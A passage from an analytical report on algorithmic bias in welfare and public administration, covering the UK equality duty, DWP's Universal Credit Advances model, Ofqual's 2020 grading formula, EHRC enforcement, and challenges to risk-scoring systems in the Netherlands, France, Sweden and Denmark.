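They built that sample from high-risk and low-risk requests "in equal proportions". If this means half of each, the reported ratio could not occur except by chance. Even if no low-risk request were fraudulent, the sample would contain half as much fraud as the referrals, which gives a ratio of 2 at most. Presumably the analysts took the same fraction of each kind, which would make the sample resemble requests in general.

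A model can be three times better than chance at finding fraud and still be wrong about most of the people it refers. If 5% of all requests were fraudulent, 14.5% of the model's referrals would be, so about six in seven of the people it held up would be honest.

The model's direct savings are small. It saved less than £5 million in three years, from about 7,000 requests that employees refused, according to *DWP Public Accounts Committee Hearing* (Schofield, 2025), a letter to MPs from the department's most senior official. That is at most about £700 per refused request. Schofield credited the department's wider controls with saving much more. The department estimates that fraud on advances fell from £20–85 million in 2021–22 to £0–60 million in 2024–25. When Trendall's colleagues asked whether the model had paid for itself, the department did not say.

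Caroline Selman of the Public Law Project, a legal charity, said the figures raise questions about whether the tool is proportionate. The department would have to prove proportionality only if it faced an indirect discrimination claim. Under section 149, it could weigh the £1.6 million annual savings against the unequal checks and lawfully decide that the savings justify them.

### The characteristics nobody tested

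The department could measure age because claimants give their date of birth. For race, religion and sexual orientation it relies on a questionnaire that claimants can skip. It analyses a characteristic only if at least 70% of the people concerned have given an answer other than "prefer not to say", and fewer than 70% of the people the model referred had done so.

Caution makes statistical sense because some people do not state their ethnicity. Suppose the model refers 1,000 people, 600 of them answer the question on ethnicity, and 120 say they are Black. The true number could be anywhere from 120 to 520, depending on the 400 who did not answer. If people who distrust the department are both more likely to skip the question and more likely to be Black, the answers will understate the proportion of Black people among those referred.

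However, the 70% rule is the department's own policy for publishing statistics, and section 149 contains no such rule. The department could survey people whose requests an employee approved after a referral. The model delayed these people needlessly, and the department knows how to reach them. Fraudsters with invented identities would not answer honestly, but the survey would not need them. Forcing every claimant to state their race or religion would be worse, since many would reasonably not want a fraud team to know. The omission of sex is harder to explain, because the department regularly publishes the numbers of men and women on Universal Credit.

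The department also understated what it knew about race. Section 9 of the Equality Act includes nationality in its definition of race, and the 2024 analysis had classed nationality as protected. But the 2025 assessment stated that nationality "is not a protected characteristic" and that age was the only one the department had measured. Under the Act, the finding that the model referred non-UK nationals 2.27 times as often is a finding about race, though it does not show whether referral rates differed by colour or ethnic origin.

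Amnesty International argued to the Public Accounts Committee, the group of MPs that examines government spending, that the department may have built systems that are "untestable for discrimination" while claiming that this excused it from its legal duty. The department told Trendall's colleagues that "real people always make the final call" and that safeguards protect genuine claimants.

Amnesty's accusation goes too far in one respect. The department has not claimed that missing data releases it from section 149, and says it had due regard to the duty at every stage. But its reply does not address the missing data. In 2024 the department had not analysed race or sex, but reasoned that it had no immediate concerns about them because its safeguards apply to everyone. The Court of Appeal rejected much the same argument in *Bridges*, and an employee who reviews requests one at a time will not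 notice if the model refers one ethnic group twice as often as another.

Under *Bridges*, the department must also make reasonable enquiries to fill the gap, and its best defence is that it has tried. In October 2023, Schofield (2023) told the committee in *TM26* that the department was using three protected characteristics, would add more, and was encouraging claimants to answer the voluntary questions. By July 2025 the department counted only one characteristic as tested. It had known of the problem since at least June 2023, when the NAO's annual audit, *Report on Accounts* (Davies, 2023), recorded that its ability to test for unfair effects was limited. Tech Monitor adds that the NAO attributed this partly to claimants not giving the information and mentioned that the department segregates data.

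In *R (DMA)* (2020), the High Court held that the Home Office had breached section 149 by failing to monitor how it housed disabled asylum seekers. A court could follow that reasoning if the department had let the gap persist without trying other methods, such as a survey, which can be run within two years.

### Who got the figures published

In 2022 the Public Accounts Committee asked the department to report every year on how its data analytics affected protected groups and vulnerable claimants, and the department agreed. In its 2023 audit, the NAO warned of an "inherent risk" that the algorithms were biased. UKAuthority's *NAO raises questions over DWP use of machine learning* notes that the NAO also mentioned some evidence of bias towards selecting older claimants. Schofield promised MPs that the department's next accounts would include a view on any bias it had found.

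Public Law Project's *DWP needs to assess bias in its automated systems, says committee* quotes the committee's finding that the department "has not yet done enough to understand the impact of machine learning". The accounts published in 2024 mentioned a fairness analysis but gave no results. Public Law Project's *DWP’s annual report leaves many questions about AI and automation unanswered* explains that the department feared publishing them would help fraudsters. The charity got a redacted copy of the 2024 analysis through a freedom of information request. Big Brother Watch's *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk* reports that the department went to court to try to keep other details of the model's data risks secret.

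The argument about fraudsters has some force for the model's inputs. Someone who knew that the model ignored requests from couples could invent a partner. Amnesty answered that people cannot change their race or disability to cheat the system. A fraudster with a false identity, however, can claim any age or nationality. Still, in July 2025 the department published the kind of age and nationality ratios it had blacked out a year earlier, so it must have decided the risk was tolerable. The transparency record followed in December, with 17 fields withheld.

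Little of this pressure was based on section 149. The NAO and the committee could press the department because they oversee public money, and the charities mainly used freedom of information law. The duty may have mattered more inside the department, which cites it in the assessment, but outsiders cannot tell whether officials would have run the analyses without it.

The clearest use of the duty was in April 2024, when the Public Law Project sent the Department for Work and Pensions a letter threatening judicial review on behalf of an organisation that advises benefit claimants. Most of the organisation's clients whose payments the department had suspended were Bulgarian. Of the letter's eight legal grounds, indirect discrimination was the fifth and the duty itself, section 149, was the last. The Public Law Project argued that the department had to enquire carefully because so many vulnerable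 people were affected, and that it was not monitoring the results. One of the department's teams had suspended 425,510 Universal Credit cases in under three years, and the department said it had no figures on how many it had since closed or reinstated. The letter does not appear to have led to a court ruling.

MPs still struggle to get figures. In October 2026 the Conservative MP Ben Spencer asked how many claims AI models had referred for investigation since 2023, and at what rates for each protected characteristic. In its answer, published in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), the department gave no numbers and said that it does not use AI to refer claims "directly for fraud investigation". That is true only in a narrow sense, because the Advances model refers requests to employees who check them before payment. In November, IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal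 Credit Reviews* (2026) reported that the department was testing another model to help choose which existing claims to review.

### A watchdog closes its review

The Independent Monitoring Authority (IMA) protects the rights that EU citizens living in Britain kept after Brexit. It looked into reports that the Advances model discriminated against certain nationalities, and closed the case on 6 August 2026 without further action. *DWP's fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (IMA, 2026) says the IMA was assured by classified information, some of which the Department for Work and Pensions showed IMA staff on a visit, that nationality "is not a risk factor in the model". The IMA concluded that EU citizens are not at increased risk of disadvantage.

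South Wales Police made a similar mistake in its 2017 assessment. A model that is not given a claimant's nationality can still pick out foreigners through other details of the claim, as the department's figures suggest. The IMA discussed the 2025 assessment with the department, and the secret data may have shown that the excess falls on people from outside Europe, but outsiders cannot check this. The IMA was also applying the Brexit agreements, not section 149, so its decision does not settle whether the department has met the duty.

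### What the courts have decided

No British court has ruled a welfare algorithm unlawful under the public sector equality duty. Of the legal challenges to government sorting tools, one about visas came closest to a hearing.

From 2015 the Home Office used software to sort visa applications into red, amber and green. The tool took account of nationality, and the Home Office kept a secret list of nationalities that it treated as higher risk. Officials examined red applications more closely and were more likely to refuse them. The Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants, a charity, applied for judicial review with the help of Foxglove, a non-profit that brings cases about technology. They argued mainly that the tool discriminated by race, but also that it reinforced its own results, because refusing people of one nationality made later applicants of that nationality look riskier.

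The Home Office stopped using the tool on 7 August 2020, before the court could hear the case and four days before the Court of Appeal ruled in *Bridges*. It promised to redesign the tool but did not accept the allegations. The campaigners got what they wanted, but the case set no precedent that other claimants could use. It is uncertain whether the campaigners would have won at a hearing, because the Equality Act lets ministers authorise some distinctions by nationality in immigration decisions, and section 149 applies only in part to immigration.

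Disabled claimants got less from their case. In 2021 Foxglove and the Greater Manchester Coalition of Disabled People began investigating an algorithm they believed was singling out disabled people for fraud investigations. Foxglove's *DWP boss admits there is bias in algorithm* quotes Neil Couling, a senior official, telling MPs that "the systems do have biases in". After three years the campaigners learned that the software scores each claim, but that caseworkers do not see the score and receive a random mix of high- and low-scoring cases. Foxglove's *We forced the DWP to explain its benefits fraud algorithm* reports that the campaigners could not prove the score affected any decision, so the case ended without a ruling.

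Foxglove thinks the department should have published this information before introducing the algorithm, but Section 149 did not clearly require that. The duty would have been a way to ask whether officials had studied the effect on disabled people at all, but Foxglove describes the dispute as one about unfair targeting, a claim its evidence could not support.

The department lost a case under section 149 in 2023, but the policy at issue involved no algorithm. K, a single mother caring for two disabled adult sons, asked the department at least four times whether it was paying her too much Universal Credit, and staff told her that the amount was right. The department had in fact overpaid her, and it later demanded the money back and refused to waive the debt. Public Law Project's *Note on R (K) v Secretary of State for Work and Pensions* (2023), by K's lawyers, records that Mrs Justice Steyn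 overturned the refusal on 7 February 2023.

K won partly because of what staff had told her and because the department had barely considered the steps she took to avoid the overpayment. But the judge also found that the department had breached section 149 when it rewrote its general policy on waiving debts. According to Doughty Street Chambers' *DWP overpayment waiver scheme unlawful*, the department had a duty to make reasonable enquiries into the policy's impact. A summary by the Discrimination Law Association says it had not meaningfully assessed the policy's disproportionate effect on people with disabilities and mental health conditions.

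The ruling makes a successful claim over the Advances model more plausible, since the department has the same duty to enquire when it runs software as when it writes a debt policy. But in K's case it had made no real enquiry into the effect on disabled people, whereas it has studied the model for years. A judge would have to decide whether figures on age, nationality, couples and illness are enough when the department has none on sex, religion, colour or ethnic origin.

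## How were welfare algorithms challenged in countries without such a duty?

Welfare agencies in the Netherlands, France, Sweden and Denmark have used software to choose which claimants to investigate, much as DWP does in Britain. None of these countries has a general equality duty as broad as section 149, although Danish law requires public authorities to take equality between women and men into account in their planning. Opponents have relied mainly on data protection law and bans on discrimination, which Zuiderveen Borgesius described in 2018 as the most relevant legal tools. They have also needed journalists to obtain evidence.

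### SyRI

The Dutch government gave its fraud detection system SyRI (System Risk Indication) a legal basis in 2014. Cities could ask the social affairs ministry to run the system in a neighbourhood, and they used it in poor districts. SyRI linked different agencies' records of residents' work, taxes, benefits, homes and debts, compared them with a risk model, and reported people who seemed worth investigating. In 2019 the newspaper de Volkskrant reported that SyRI had not uncovered a single new case of fraud.

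Five organisations and two individuals sued the state. They had no figures on whom the system had picked out, and the ministry refused to disclose the risk model. They would therefore have struggled to prove discrimination, so they relied mainly on Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private and family life. *Briefly Noted* (2020) reports that Philip Alston, the UN's special rapporteur on extreme poverty, supported them with a brief to the court.

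The claimants who challenged SyRI, a Dutch system for detecting welfare fraud, won on 5 February 2020. According to The Hague District Court's *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020), the judges held that the legislation behind SyRI did not comply with Article 8 of the Convention. They accepted that the state could use new technology against fraud, but thought the law failed to balance that aim fairly against privacy, mainly because outsiders could not check how SyRI worked. *Dutch Court Rules Welfare Surveillance System Violates ECHR*, a summary by the campaign group Liberties, adds that there was a substantial risk of discrimination by income and ethnicity. The judges did not find that SyRI had discriminated, but they could not tell whether the government had dealt with the risk, and they held that against it.

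This is close to the reasoning in *Bridges*, but the Dutch judges set aside the legislation itself, so the government could not continue using SyRI just by completing more paperwork. Privacy First, one of the claimants, notes that Rotterdam and other cities had already stopped using SyRI in 2019 because of the lawsuit, and that the government did not appeal. The case brought no compensation for anyone the system had reported. In 2024 the Dutch parliament passed a broader law on data sharing between agencies, which opponents nicknamed "Super SyRI".

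### The childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority pays parents an allowance towards childcare. From 2013 it used a model to score applications for the risk of errors and fraud, and an employee reviewed those with the highest scores. According to a 2021 Amnesty International report, the employee was not told why an application had scored highly. One of the model's indicators was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality.

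A high score was so damaging because the authority often demanded the whole allowance back if parents had made a small mistake, such as failing to pay part of their own contribution. Many families owed tens of thousands of euros. The Netherlands' highest administrative court accepted this approach until October 2019. The model influenced which families faced the rule but did not create it.

Parents' lawyers, two members of parliament critical of the government, and journalists at Trouw and RTL Nieuws exposed the scandal between about 2017 and 2019. The Dutch data protection regulator then investigated and reported in July 2020 that the tax authority had unlawfully kept data on the second nationality of Dutch citizens, 1.4 million of whom were still in its systems in 2018. It also found that the authority's use of nationality in its risk model, which ended in October 2018, was unlawful and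 discriminatory.

The Dutch data protection regulator fined the tax authority €2.75 million in 2021. In 2022 it fined the authority another €3.7 million over a separate blacklist of suspected fraudsters, with about 270,000 people on it. The fines moved money from one part of the state to another, and parents received none of it. Their compensation came from a political decision in December 2020 to give each affected parent at least €30,000. The government resigned over the scandal the next month.

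The regulator could use data protection law without proving how many parents had been wrongly investigated, because processing nationality in this way was itself a breach. Applying the ban on discrimination took longer. In 2022, after the government had started paying compensation, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights found that the authority had selected parents of foreign origin for checks more often than others. It concluded that this created a presumption of discrimination, which the authority would have to disprove in individual cases.

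### Student grants

Dutch students who live away from their parents can get a larger grant. From 2012 the agency that pays the grants, known as DUO, used a risk profile to help decide whose address to check. Students were scored as higher risk if they were young, attended a vocational college rather than a university, or lived near their parents. Inspectors visited some of them at home. Students DUO judged to be living with their parents had to repay the extra money and often pay a fine.

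The profile did not use ethnicity, but DUO investigated students with a migration background more often because they are more likely to attend vocational colleges and to live close to their parents.

In June 2023 the investigative platform Investico, Trouw and the broadcaster NOS reported that lawyers for accused students had almost exclusively represented people with a migration background. This was weak evidence by itself, because the lawyers saw only students who challenged DUO's decisions, but the minister responded by suspending the profile and ordering an investigation.

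Researchers then compared DUO's selections with data on migration background from the national statistics office. DUO had never recorded ethnicity, but the statistics office could supply totals for each group without telling DUO anything about individual students. DWP might be able to fill some gaps in its own analyses in a similar way.

The investigation confirmed the gap, and in March 2024 the minister apologised for indirect discrimination. DUO could not justify the profile, partly because it had never properly tested the assumptions behind the criteria. In November 2024 the data protection regulator also found the checks discriminatory and unlawful. The government set aside €61 million to repay more than 10,000 students.

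The DUO case is the best example of a ban on discrimination working against a welfare algorithm. The law covered neutral rules with unequal effects, and the state couldn't justify this one. Students got their money back without each having to sue, which is far more than Bridges or Ewert won. But the profile had been in use for 11 years. A duty like section 149 would have required DUO to look for the unequal effect in 2012, when the comparison with the statistics office's data would have taken little effort.

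### The French risk score

France's family benefits fund, the Cnaf, has used software since 2011 to help choose which recipients to check. *La lutte contre la fraude aux prestations sociales* (2026), a report by the Défenseur des droits, the country's rights ombudsman and equality body, explains that the current model replaced a 2018 version this year. It is used to find households likely to have been overpaid by at least €600 over six months, whether through fraud or honest mistakes. The Cnaf built it from a nationally representative sample of files, which is better than relying only on past fraud investigations.

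La Quadrature du Net, a digital rights group, leads the legal challenge to CNAF's scoring software. Its *CNAF's discriminatory scoring algorithm* (2026) says the software calculates more than 13 million scores a month from the data of more than 32 million people. According to the Défenseur des droits, the score led to 6.5% of document checks and home visits combined, and to about half of the 91,000 home visits in 2024. During a visit, inspectors can question neighbours and look at any document in the home. The group's *Mémoire en réplique* mentions inspectors counting the toothbrushes in a bathroom, presumably to find out whether a claimant has a partner.

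The Cnaf published the code of its new model on 15 January 2026. It shows how much each circumstance changes the odds of a large overpayment, meaning the probability that there is one divided by the probability that there is not. La Quadrature du Net's *Mémoire en observations* (2026) lists the main multipliers. In the part of the model for months without pre-filled income data, they include:

- an in-work benefit of more than €250 a month: 2.7
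- total benefits of more than €1,400 a month: 1.9
- a child over 19: 1.5
- a partner who does not work: 1.3
- an income of twice the minimum wage: 0.5

These multiply. A household with the first four has 2.7 × 1.9 × 1.5 × 1.3, or about ten times, the odds of an otherwise identical household with none of them. If the second household had a 1% chance of a large overpayment, the first would have about a 9% chance.

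Fifteen organisations took the case to the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, in October 2024, and ten more have since joined. Their main arguments are that the score uses too much personal data for what it achieves, breaks the EU data protection rule against important decisions made solely by automated means, and discriminates indirectly against groups such as single mothers and foreigners.

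On automation, the Cnaf replies that an officer always decides whether to open a check. But its own figures show that the score matters a great deal. Within a year, officers checked 28% of households with scores between 0.6 and 0.7, and 63% of those above 0.9. The ombudsman's inspections suggest that the Cnaf's argument is stronger for home visits, which managers choose from the list by their own criteria, than for document checks, nearly all of which they must carry out.

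The evidence of discrimination comes largely from the Cnaf. In October 2025 its statisticians compared all claimants with the 5% of households that had the highest scores. Single parents, particularly women, and couples with at least one foreign partner were over-represented in the top 5%. The Cnaf gave the study to its AI ethics committee, which includes some of the organisations suing it, and those organisations submitted it to the court. The Cnaf now argues that the study is unreliable. That is hard to accept, since the study covered every claimant in 2024 and the top 5% closely resembled the households that officers checked.

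The study does not settle the case, because the Cnaf can still try to justify the gap. It says its targeting naturally falls more on low-income households. This has some logic, because a family whose benefits change with its earnings has more opportunities to be overpaid than one on a fixed allowance. But once the claimants have shown facts that suggest discrimination, French law requires the Cnaf to prove that the extra checks are necessary and appropriate. In October 2025 the ombudsman told the court, in an opinion that does not bind the judges, that the Cnaf had not supplied enough information to prove this.

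French discrimination law also protects people who are vulnerable because of their economic situation, whereas a British claimant cannot allege discrimination merely because an algorithm targets poor people. It covers family status more widely than the Equality Act, which protects marriage and civil partnership. The claimants argue that an association can use the rule on the burden of proof without naming a victim, as the EU Court of Justice has allowed elsewhere. If the Conseil d'État agrees, no individual will have to prove how the score affected her.

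The change of model could have left the court ruling on software that the Cnaf no longer used. The claimants have therefore asked the judges to consider the new version too, relying on a 2021 decision that allows judges to strike down a rule that has become unlawful since its adoption. They want the Cnaf to stop using the score and have not asked for compensation. La Quadrature du Net expected a hearing in spring 2026, but the Conseil d'État does not appear to have ruled by early December. If it refers the case to the EU Court of Justice, as the claimants want, a final answer could take years. The Cnaf presents its 2026 model as more transparent, and says it detected €508.8 million of fraud in 2025, up from €449.2 million in 2024. Those totals cover all its checks, so they do not show how much the score contributed.

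### Sweden and Denmark

Sweden's social insurance agency has used machine learning since 2013 to pick out suspicious claims for a benefit for parents who stay home with a sick child. The highest-scoring claims go to fraud investigators, who can search social media, get information from schools and banks, and interview neighbours.

In November 2024 the non-profit newsroom Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet published an analysis of more than 6,000 people whom Sweden's social insurance agency had investigated in 2017. The data came from the country's social insurance inspectorate, after the agency had refused to release details of its model. Some of the people investigated had been chosen at random, so the journalists could estimate how common mistakes were in each group and compare that with the model's choices. The model was more likely to wrongly select women, people with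 a foreign background, those on low incomes and those without a degree.

The inspectorate had concluded in 2018 that the model did not treat people equally. The agency disputed the analysis and kept using the model. When the journalists published their findings six years later, the agency said the system complied with Swedish law. Amnesty International called for the agency to stop using it. The inspectorate, which had access to the data, had done roughly what section 149 would require, but it could not make the agency act.

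Fewer figures are available for Denmark. Amnesty reported in November 2024 that the national benefits authority and its partners used up to 60 models to find possible fraud. One estimates whether people who claim benefits as single are really single, partly by looking for unusual living arrangements. Another uses citizenship to look for strong ties to countries outside the European Economic Area. Amnesty argued that these models target migrants and families that do not fit Danish norms.

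Amnesty based this mainly on the models' design and on interviews, because the authority would not give it full access to the system. It could show that the authority used citizenship, but not how many more innocent foreigners than Danes had been investigated. The authority rejected Amnesty's comparison with social scoring and said citizenship was not sensitive personal data. It may be right about citizenship under data protection law, which does not list nationality among its special categories, but using citizenship could still be discriminatory. Neither the Swedish nor the Danish findings appear to have led to a court ruling or repayments.

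### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam did much of what a positive duty is supposed to achieve without having one. It wanted software to help decide which welfare applications needed a closer look, hoping to investigate fewer people and catch more mistakes. Its model, Smart Check, used 15 pieces of information, such as an applicant's assets and earlier benefit claims, but not nationality, sex or age. Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and Trouw reported on the project in June 2025, after the city gave them access to the model and its test results.

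The developers trained the algorithm on about 3,400 past investigations and tested it for bias before using it. It wrongly flagged applicants with a non-Dutch nationality more often than Dutch applicants, even though nationality was not one of its inputs.

To correct this, the team changed how much each past case counted in training. Suppose the city had investigated 100 Dutch and 100 foreign applicants, and had found errors in 40 of the Dutch files and 60 of the foreign ones. A model trained on these files would learn to associate errors with anything that foreign applicants had in common. The team could count each foreign file with an error as 0.83 of a case and each one without as 1.25, and swap these weights for Dutch files. Both groups would then have an error rate of 50% in the training data. The city applied this general method to its real files, and the gap by nationality nearly disappeared.

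In 2023 the city tried the corrected model on almost 1,600 real applications over about three months. Bias returned in a different form, and the model now wrongly flagged Dutch applicants and women more often. It also flagged more people than the city's own staff did, but was not clearly better at finding those who needed investigating.

The correction may have failed because new applicants differed from the people in the old files, or because adjusting the model for nationality changed how it treated other groups. Either way, a test on past cases could not have shown how the model would behave on new ones.

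The city ended the project in November 2023 after spending about €500,000 on it. A council that represents welfare recipients had opposed the model from early on because its members objected to treating applicants as suspects, even if the software did so fairly.

Amsterdam and Britain's police chiefs both had test results, but only Amsterdam gave up its software. The police chiefs raised their threshold because of bias, then lowered it again when forces complained. Amsterdam's choice was easier because Smart Check had not proved useful and nobody had come to depend on it. We cannot know what the city would have done if the model had caught twice as many errors as its staff. Dropping the model did not make the staff's decisions fair, and the city would have to test them in the same way to find out whether they were.

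### How far the comparison goes

The continental cases show that people can stop or change a biased algorithm without a general equality duty, but not that such a duty is useless. Britain also has privacy and data protection law, and Bridges won on both as well as on section 149. The cases also don't show that continental law is quicker. SyRI had a legal basis for six years, DUO used its profile for 11, and the Cnaf has used its scoring for 15.

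The duty would most likely help by making an agency investigate earlier. DUO's managers never tested whether their criteria affected ethnic groups differently, and the Swedish agency could dismiss an inspector's findings without doing better research of its own. DWP has at least studied its Advances model repeatedly, but it kept the model after finding gaps. Earlier discovery might therefore not have helped Dutch students unless the ban or politicians then made DUO act.

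Other differences, such as access to files, could explain the results just as well as the law does. Dutch researchers could compare DUO's decisions with official statistics, and French campaigners received the Cnaf's study through its ethics committee, but Amnesty had much less to work with in Denmark. The Dutch data protection regulator also investigated and fined the tax authority, so parents did not have to prove everything themselves.

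Money also affects who can bring a challenge. The losing party in the Netherlands or France usually pays only a modest share of the other side's costs. A charity that loses a judicial review in England may owe much more unless the court sets a limit. The Netherlands also subsidises lawyers for people on low incomes, and lawyers' client lists first alerted journalists to the pattern in student grants.

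Press attention affects which cases become known. Lighthouse Reports worked on the investigations in France, Sweden, Denmark and Amsterdam. A country where no journalist has obtained the data may have models that are just as biased, so these cases cannot show how often algorithms discriminate under each kind of law.

Finally, the Dutch cases influenced one another. The childcare scandal brought down a government, which no biased algorithm has done in Britain. The student-grant story appeared two years later, the same year Amsterdam ran its pilot. Ministers and city officials therefore had strong political reasons to take bias seriously, whatever the law required.

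## What must regulators themselves do?

Britain has no single regulator for AI, but at least 13 regulators have some responsibility for it, according to Computer Weekly. Regulators that are public authorities must themselves comply with the equality duty when they write rules, publish guidance or choose whom to investigate. One of them, the EHRC, also enforces the duty. In 2023 the government proposed a further, AI-specific duty for regulators, but it never became law.

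### Ofqual's grading algorithm

Ofqual, which regulates exams and qualifications in England, acknowledges in its *Equalities report 2021* (2021) that it owes the equality duty. In 2020 it had to apply the duty to its own algorithm. The government had cancelled that summer's exams because of the Covid pandemic, and ministers wanted grades broadly in line with earlier years.

For each subject, teachers sent in the grade they thought each student would have achieved and a ranking of the students from strongest to weakest. In most classes the algorithm did not use the teachers' grades at all. It predicted what share of a school's students should get each grade, and gave the grades out in rank order. The prediction came from a short formula:

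P = C + r × (q − p)

C is the share of the school's students who got that grade in recent years. The rest of the formula adjusts for the ability of this year's students, judged by their earlier exams (GCSEs, for A levels). q is the share of this year's students expected to get the grade, based on national patterns, and p is the same figure for the school's earlier students. Ofqual could not find earlier exam results for everyone, so r scales the adjustment by the share of students whose results it found.

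Suppose 10% of a school's chemistry students got an A* in the previous three years. Based on GCSE results, one would expect 12% of this year's students to get one, compared with 9% of the earlier students. If Ofqual could match 80% of the students to their GCSE results, the school's A* rate would be 10% + 0.8 × (12% − 9%) = 12.4%, or about three students in a class of 25. If the teacher thought five students deserved an A*, those ranked fourth and fifth would not get one. A school with similar students every year and no recent A* would get none, however good its best student was.

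Ofqual considered the formula unreliable for small classes, so it used the teachers' grades alone where a school had about five students or fewer in a subject, and a mixture of the two up to about 15. Teachers had been more generous than exams usually are, and private schools have more small classes. When students received their A-level results on 13 August 2020, the algorithm had lowered about 39% of the teachers' grades. The share of A and A* grades had risen by 4.7 percentage points at private schools and by 2 points at state comprehensives.

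### What Ofqual checked

Ofqual had looked for unequal effects before results day. Its *Equalities analysis* (2020) examined how much a change in a school's demographic make-up from one year to the next would affect its grades. This was a sensible question, because the formula relies on past students to predict the results of present ones. If a boys' school has just begun to admit girls, for example, the GCSE adjustment helps if the girls arrive with better GCSEs, but not if girls do better at A level than boys with the same GCSEs.

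Ofqual also compared results across groups. *Exams 2020* (Whittaker, 2020) reports that the regulator found "no evidence" that the 2020 grading system systematically disadvantaged poorer pupils or people with protected characteristics. Ofqual did find that 6,300 GCSE entries, most of them from private schools, may have received grades that were much too high.

A comparison of groups can miss serious mistakes about individuals. If an algorithm wrongly lowers the grades of ten Asian students at weak schools and wrongly raises those of ten at strong schools, the average for Asian students can stay the same even though 20 students have the wrong grade. Ofqual, the schools inspectorate and the education department later studied the worst-affected students in *Grading gaps in summer 2020*, which examines who received calculated grades that were at least three grades lower, across their A levels,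 than their teachers had proposed.

The legal threats relied mainly on other laws. Foxglove, whose visa case had ended a week earlier, wrote to Ofqual on behalf of Curtis Parfitt-Ford, an A-level student in London. It made two main arguments. The first was that Ofqual had exceeded its powers, because Parliament had told it to make sure grades reflected what students knew, and the algorithm in effect graded schools. The second was that Ofqual had broken data protection rules on fairness and automated decisions. Ofqual denied that the decisions were automated, saying that teachers had supplied the rankings.

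No court heard the case. Scotland had dropped a similar method two days before the English results came out, students protested in London, and Conservative MPs complained. On 17 August Ofqual and the government gave way and let each student keep the teacher's grade or the calculated one, whichever was higher.

A claim under section 149 would probably have failed. Ofqual had studied the effects on protected groups far more thoroughly than South Wales Police had. The inequality that angered people most was between types of school, and neither poverty nor attending a large state college is a protected characteristic. The Equality Act contains a separate duty to consider inequalities that result from socio-economic disadvantage, but ministers had not brought it into force in England.

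### Guidance, and decisions not to investigate

Regulators more often affect AI by telling other organisations how to use it. In 2020 the Committee on Standards in Public Life, an official adviser on ethics in government, heard that it was unclear how the Equality Act applied to automated decisions, according to its *AI follow up report*. In 2023 the EHRC complained that the government's plan for regulating AI did not mention regulators' own obligations under the equality duty, Computer Weekly reported.

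Suppose a financial regulator is writing guidance for lenders that use AI to score mortgage applicants. Due regard would mean asking whether the scores might lead lenders to turn down more older people, women or ethnic minorities. If the regulator did not know, *Bridges* suggests that it should make reasonable enquiries, perhaps by asking a few large lenders for their refusal rates by age and sex. It would then have to consider telling every lender to run the same check, though it could lawfully decide not to because of the cost. If nobody at the regulator had considered the question, it would be in much the same position as DWP when it rewrote its debt policy in K's case.

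A regulator's decision not to investigate is harder to challenge. In *Pieretti v Enfield* (2010), a homelessness case, the Court of Appeal held that the earlier disability duty applied to individual decisions as well as policies, so in principle a regulator must consider equality when it closes a complaint. But no regulator can investigate everything, and judges are reluctant to reorder a regulator's priorities.

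A claimant might do better to challenge a regulator's policy for choosing cases. A regulator that investigates whatever people complain about most will rarely look at software that ranks people without their knowledge, because they won't know to complain. Such a policy would have the same weakness as the ban on discrimination, and a regulator with due regard should notice it.

The ICO has chosen to look for problems itself in one area, police use of facial recognition. Its *AI and biometrics strategy update* (2026) lists audits at the South Wales, Gwent, Essex and Leicestershire forces. Even so, it learned of the bias in the Police National Database more than a year after the police chiefs did.

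### The EHRC's enforcement powers

Under section 31 of the Equality Act 2006, the EHRC can assess whether a public body is complying with the equality duty. It has to give the body terms of reference and a chance to comment. During the assessment it can order anyone, not just the body concerned, to hand over documents or give evidence.

The EHRC's power to demand information from suppliers could matter a great deal for AI. In *Bridges*, the supplier would not tell the police what was in its training data. If the EHRC had been assessing the force, it could have demanded that information from the supplier, though the supplier could have asked a court to cancel the demand as unnecessary or unreasonable.

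If the EHRC then thinks the body has broken the duty, it can issue a compliance notice under section 32. The notice requires the body to comply and to explain in writing, within 28 days, what it has done or proposes to do. If the body does not do so, the EHRC can ask a court to order it to. The EHRC must carry out an assessment before it can issue a notice for the general duty in section 149, but not for specific duties, such as publishing equality information every year. It cannot fine anyone for breaching either kind of duty.

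The EHRC often prefers an agreement under section 23 of the same Act, in which an organisation promises to carry out an action plan and the EHRC holds back from further enforcement. It reached one with the Home Office, which had broken the equality duty in its "hostile environment" policies. These aimed to make life difficult for people without permission to live in Britain, but they also harmed members of the Windrush generation, who had come legally from the Caribbean and elsewhere decades earlier. According to the EHRC's *Annual report and accounts 2024–25* (2025), the Home Office trained its staff in the duty, improved its advice to ministers and made senior officials responsible for compliance over three years.

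### The project with 30 councils

In September 2022 the EHRC announced that it would work with about 30 local authorities to understand how they used AI in services such as benefits. *Equality watchdog takes action to address discrimination in use of artificial intelligence* (EHRC, 2022) mentions concerns that automated systems were wrongly flagging certain families as a fraud risk. The EHRC promised initial findings in early 2023.

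The EHRC has published few findings. In its annual report, it says it found that public authorities needed practical guidance on considering equality when they buy AI. It does not appear to have published the names of the councils, the software they used, or how many had tested for unequal effects. It held a webinar for just over 60 people and helped to bring about *Responsibly buying AI*, a guide that the Local Government Association, the councils' national association, launched in April 2025. The guide sets out questions for each member of staff involved in a purchase.

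That guide could help the hypothetical council ask its supplier for test results by sex. But the EHRC started the project to look into suspected discrimination, and two and a half years later it ended by producing advice. A council that had been flagging the wrong families would discover this through the guide only if its own staff checked.

The EHRC has enforced publication duties more firmly. It checked 97 local authorities, about a quarter of the total, and found that compliance with the duty to publish equality information and objectives had fallen significantly since 2012. Only about 16% were doing well, and about 25% had published little or no information, or information that was years out of date. The EHRC followed up with the 25 worst performers until all of them complied. Even so, an authority could publish everything the regulations require without mentioning that it uses an algorithm.

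### Wales, Whitehall and DWP

On 21 November 2025 the EHRC announced a section 23 agreement with the Welsh Government over that government's failure to comply with the equality duty. Five days later it said it had written to the most senior officials of 15 UK government departments to remind them of their obligations. According to *Regulator reminds UK government departments of equality duties* (2025), the EHRC will monitor whether departments publish equality information and set specific, measurable objectives. The announcement does not mention AI, although the Treasury and the science department were among those that received letters.

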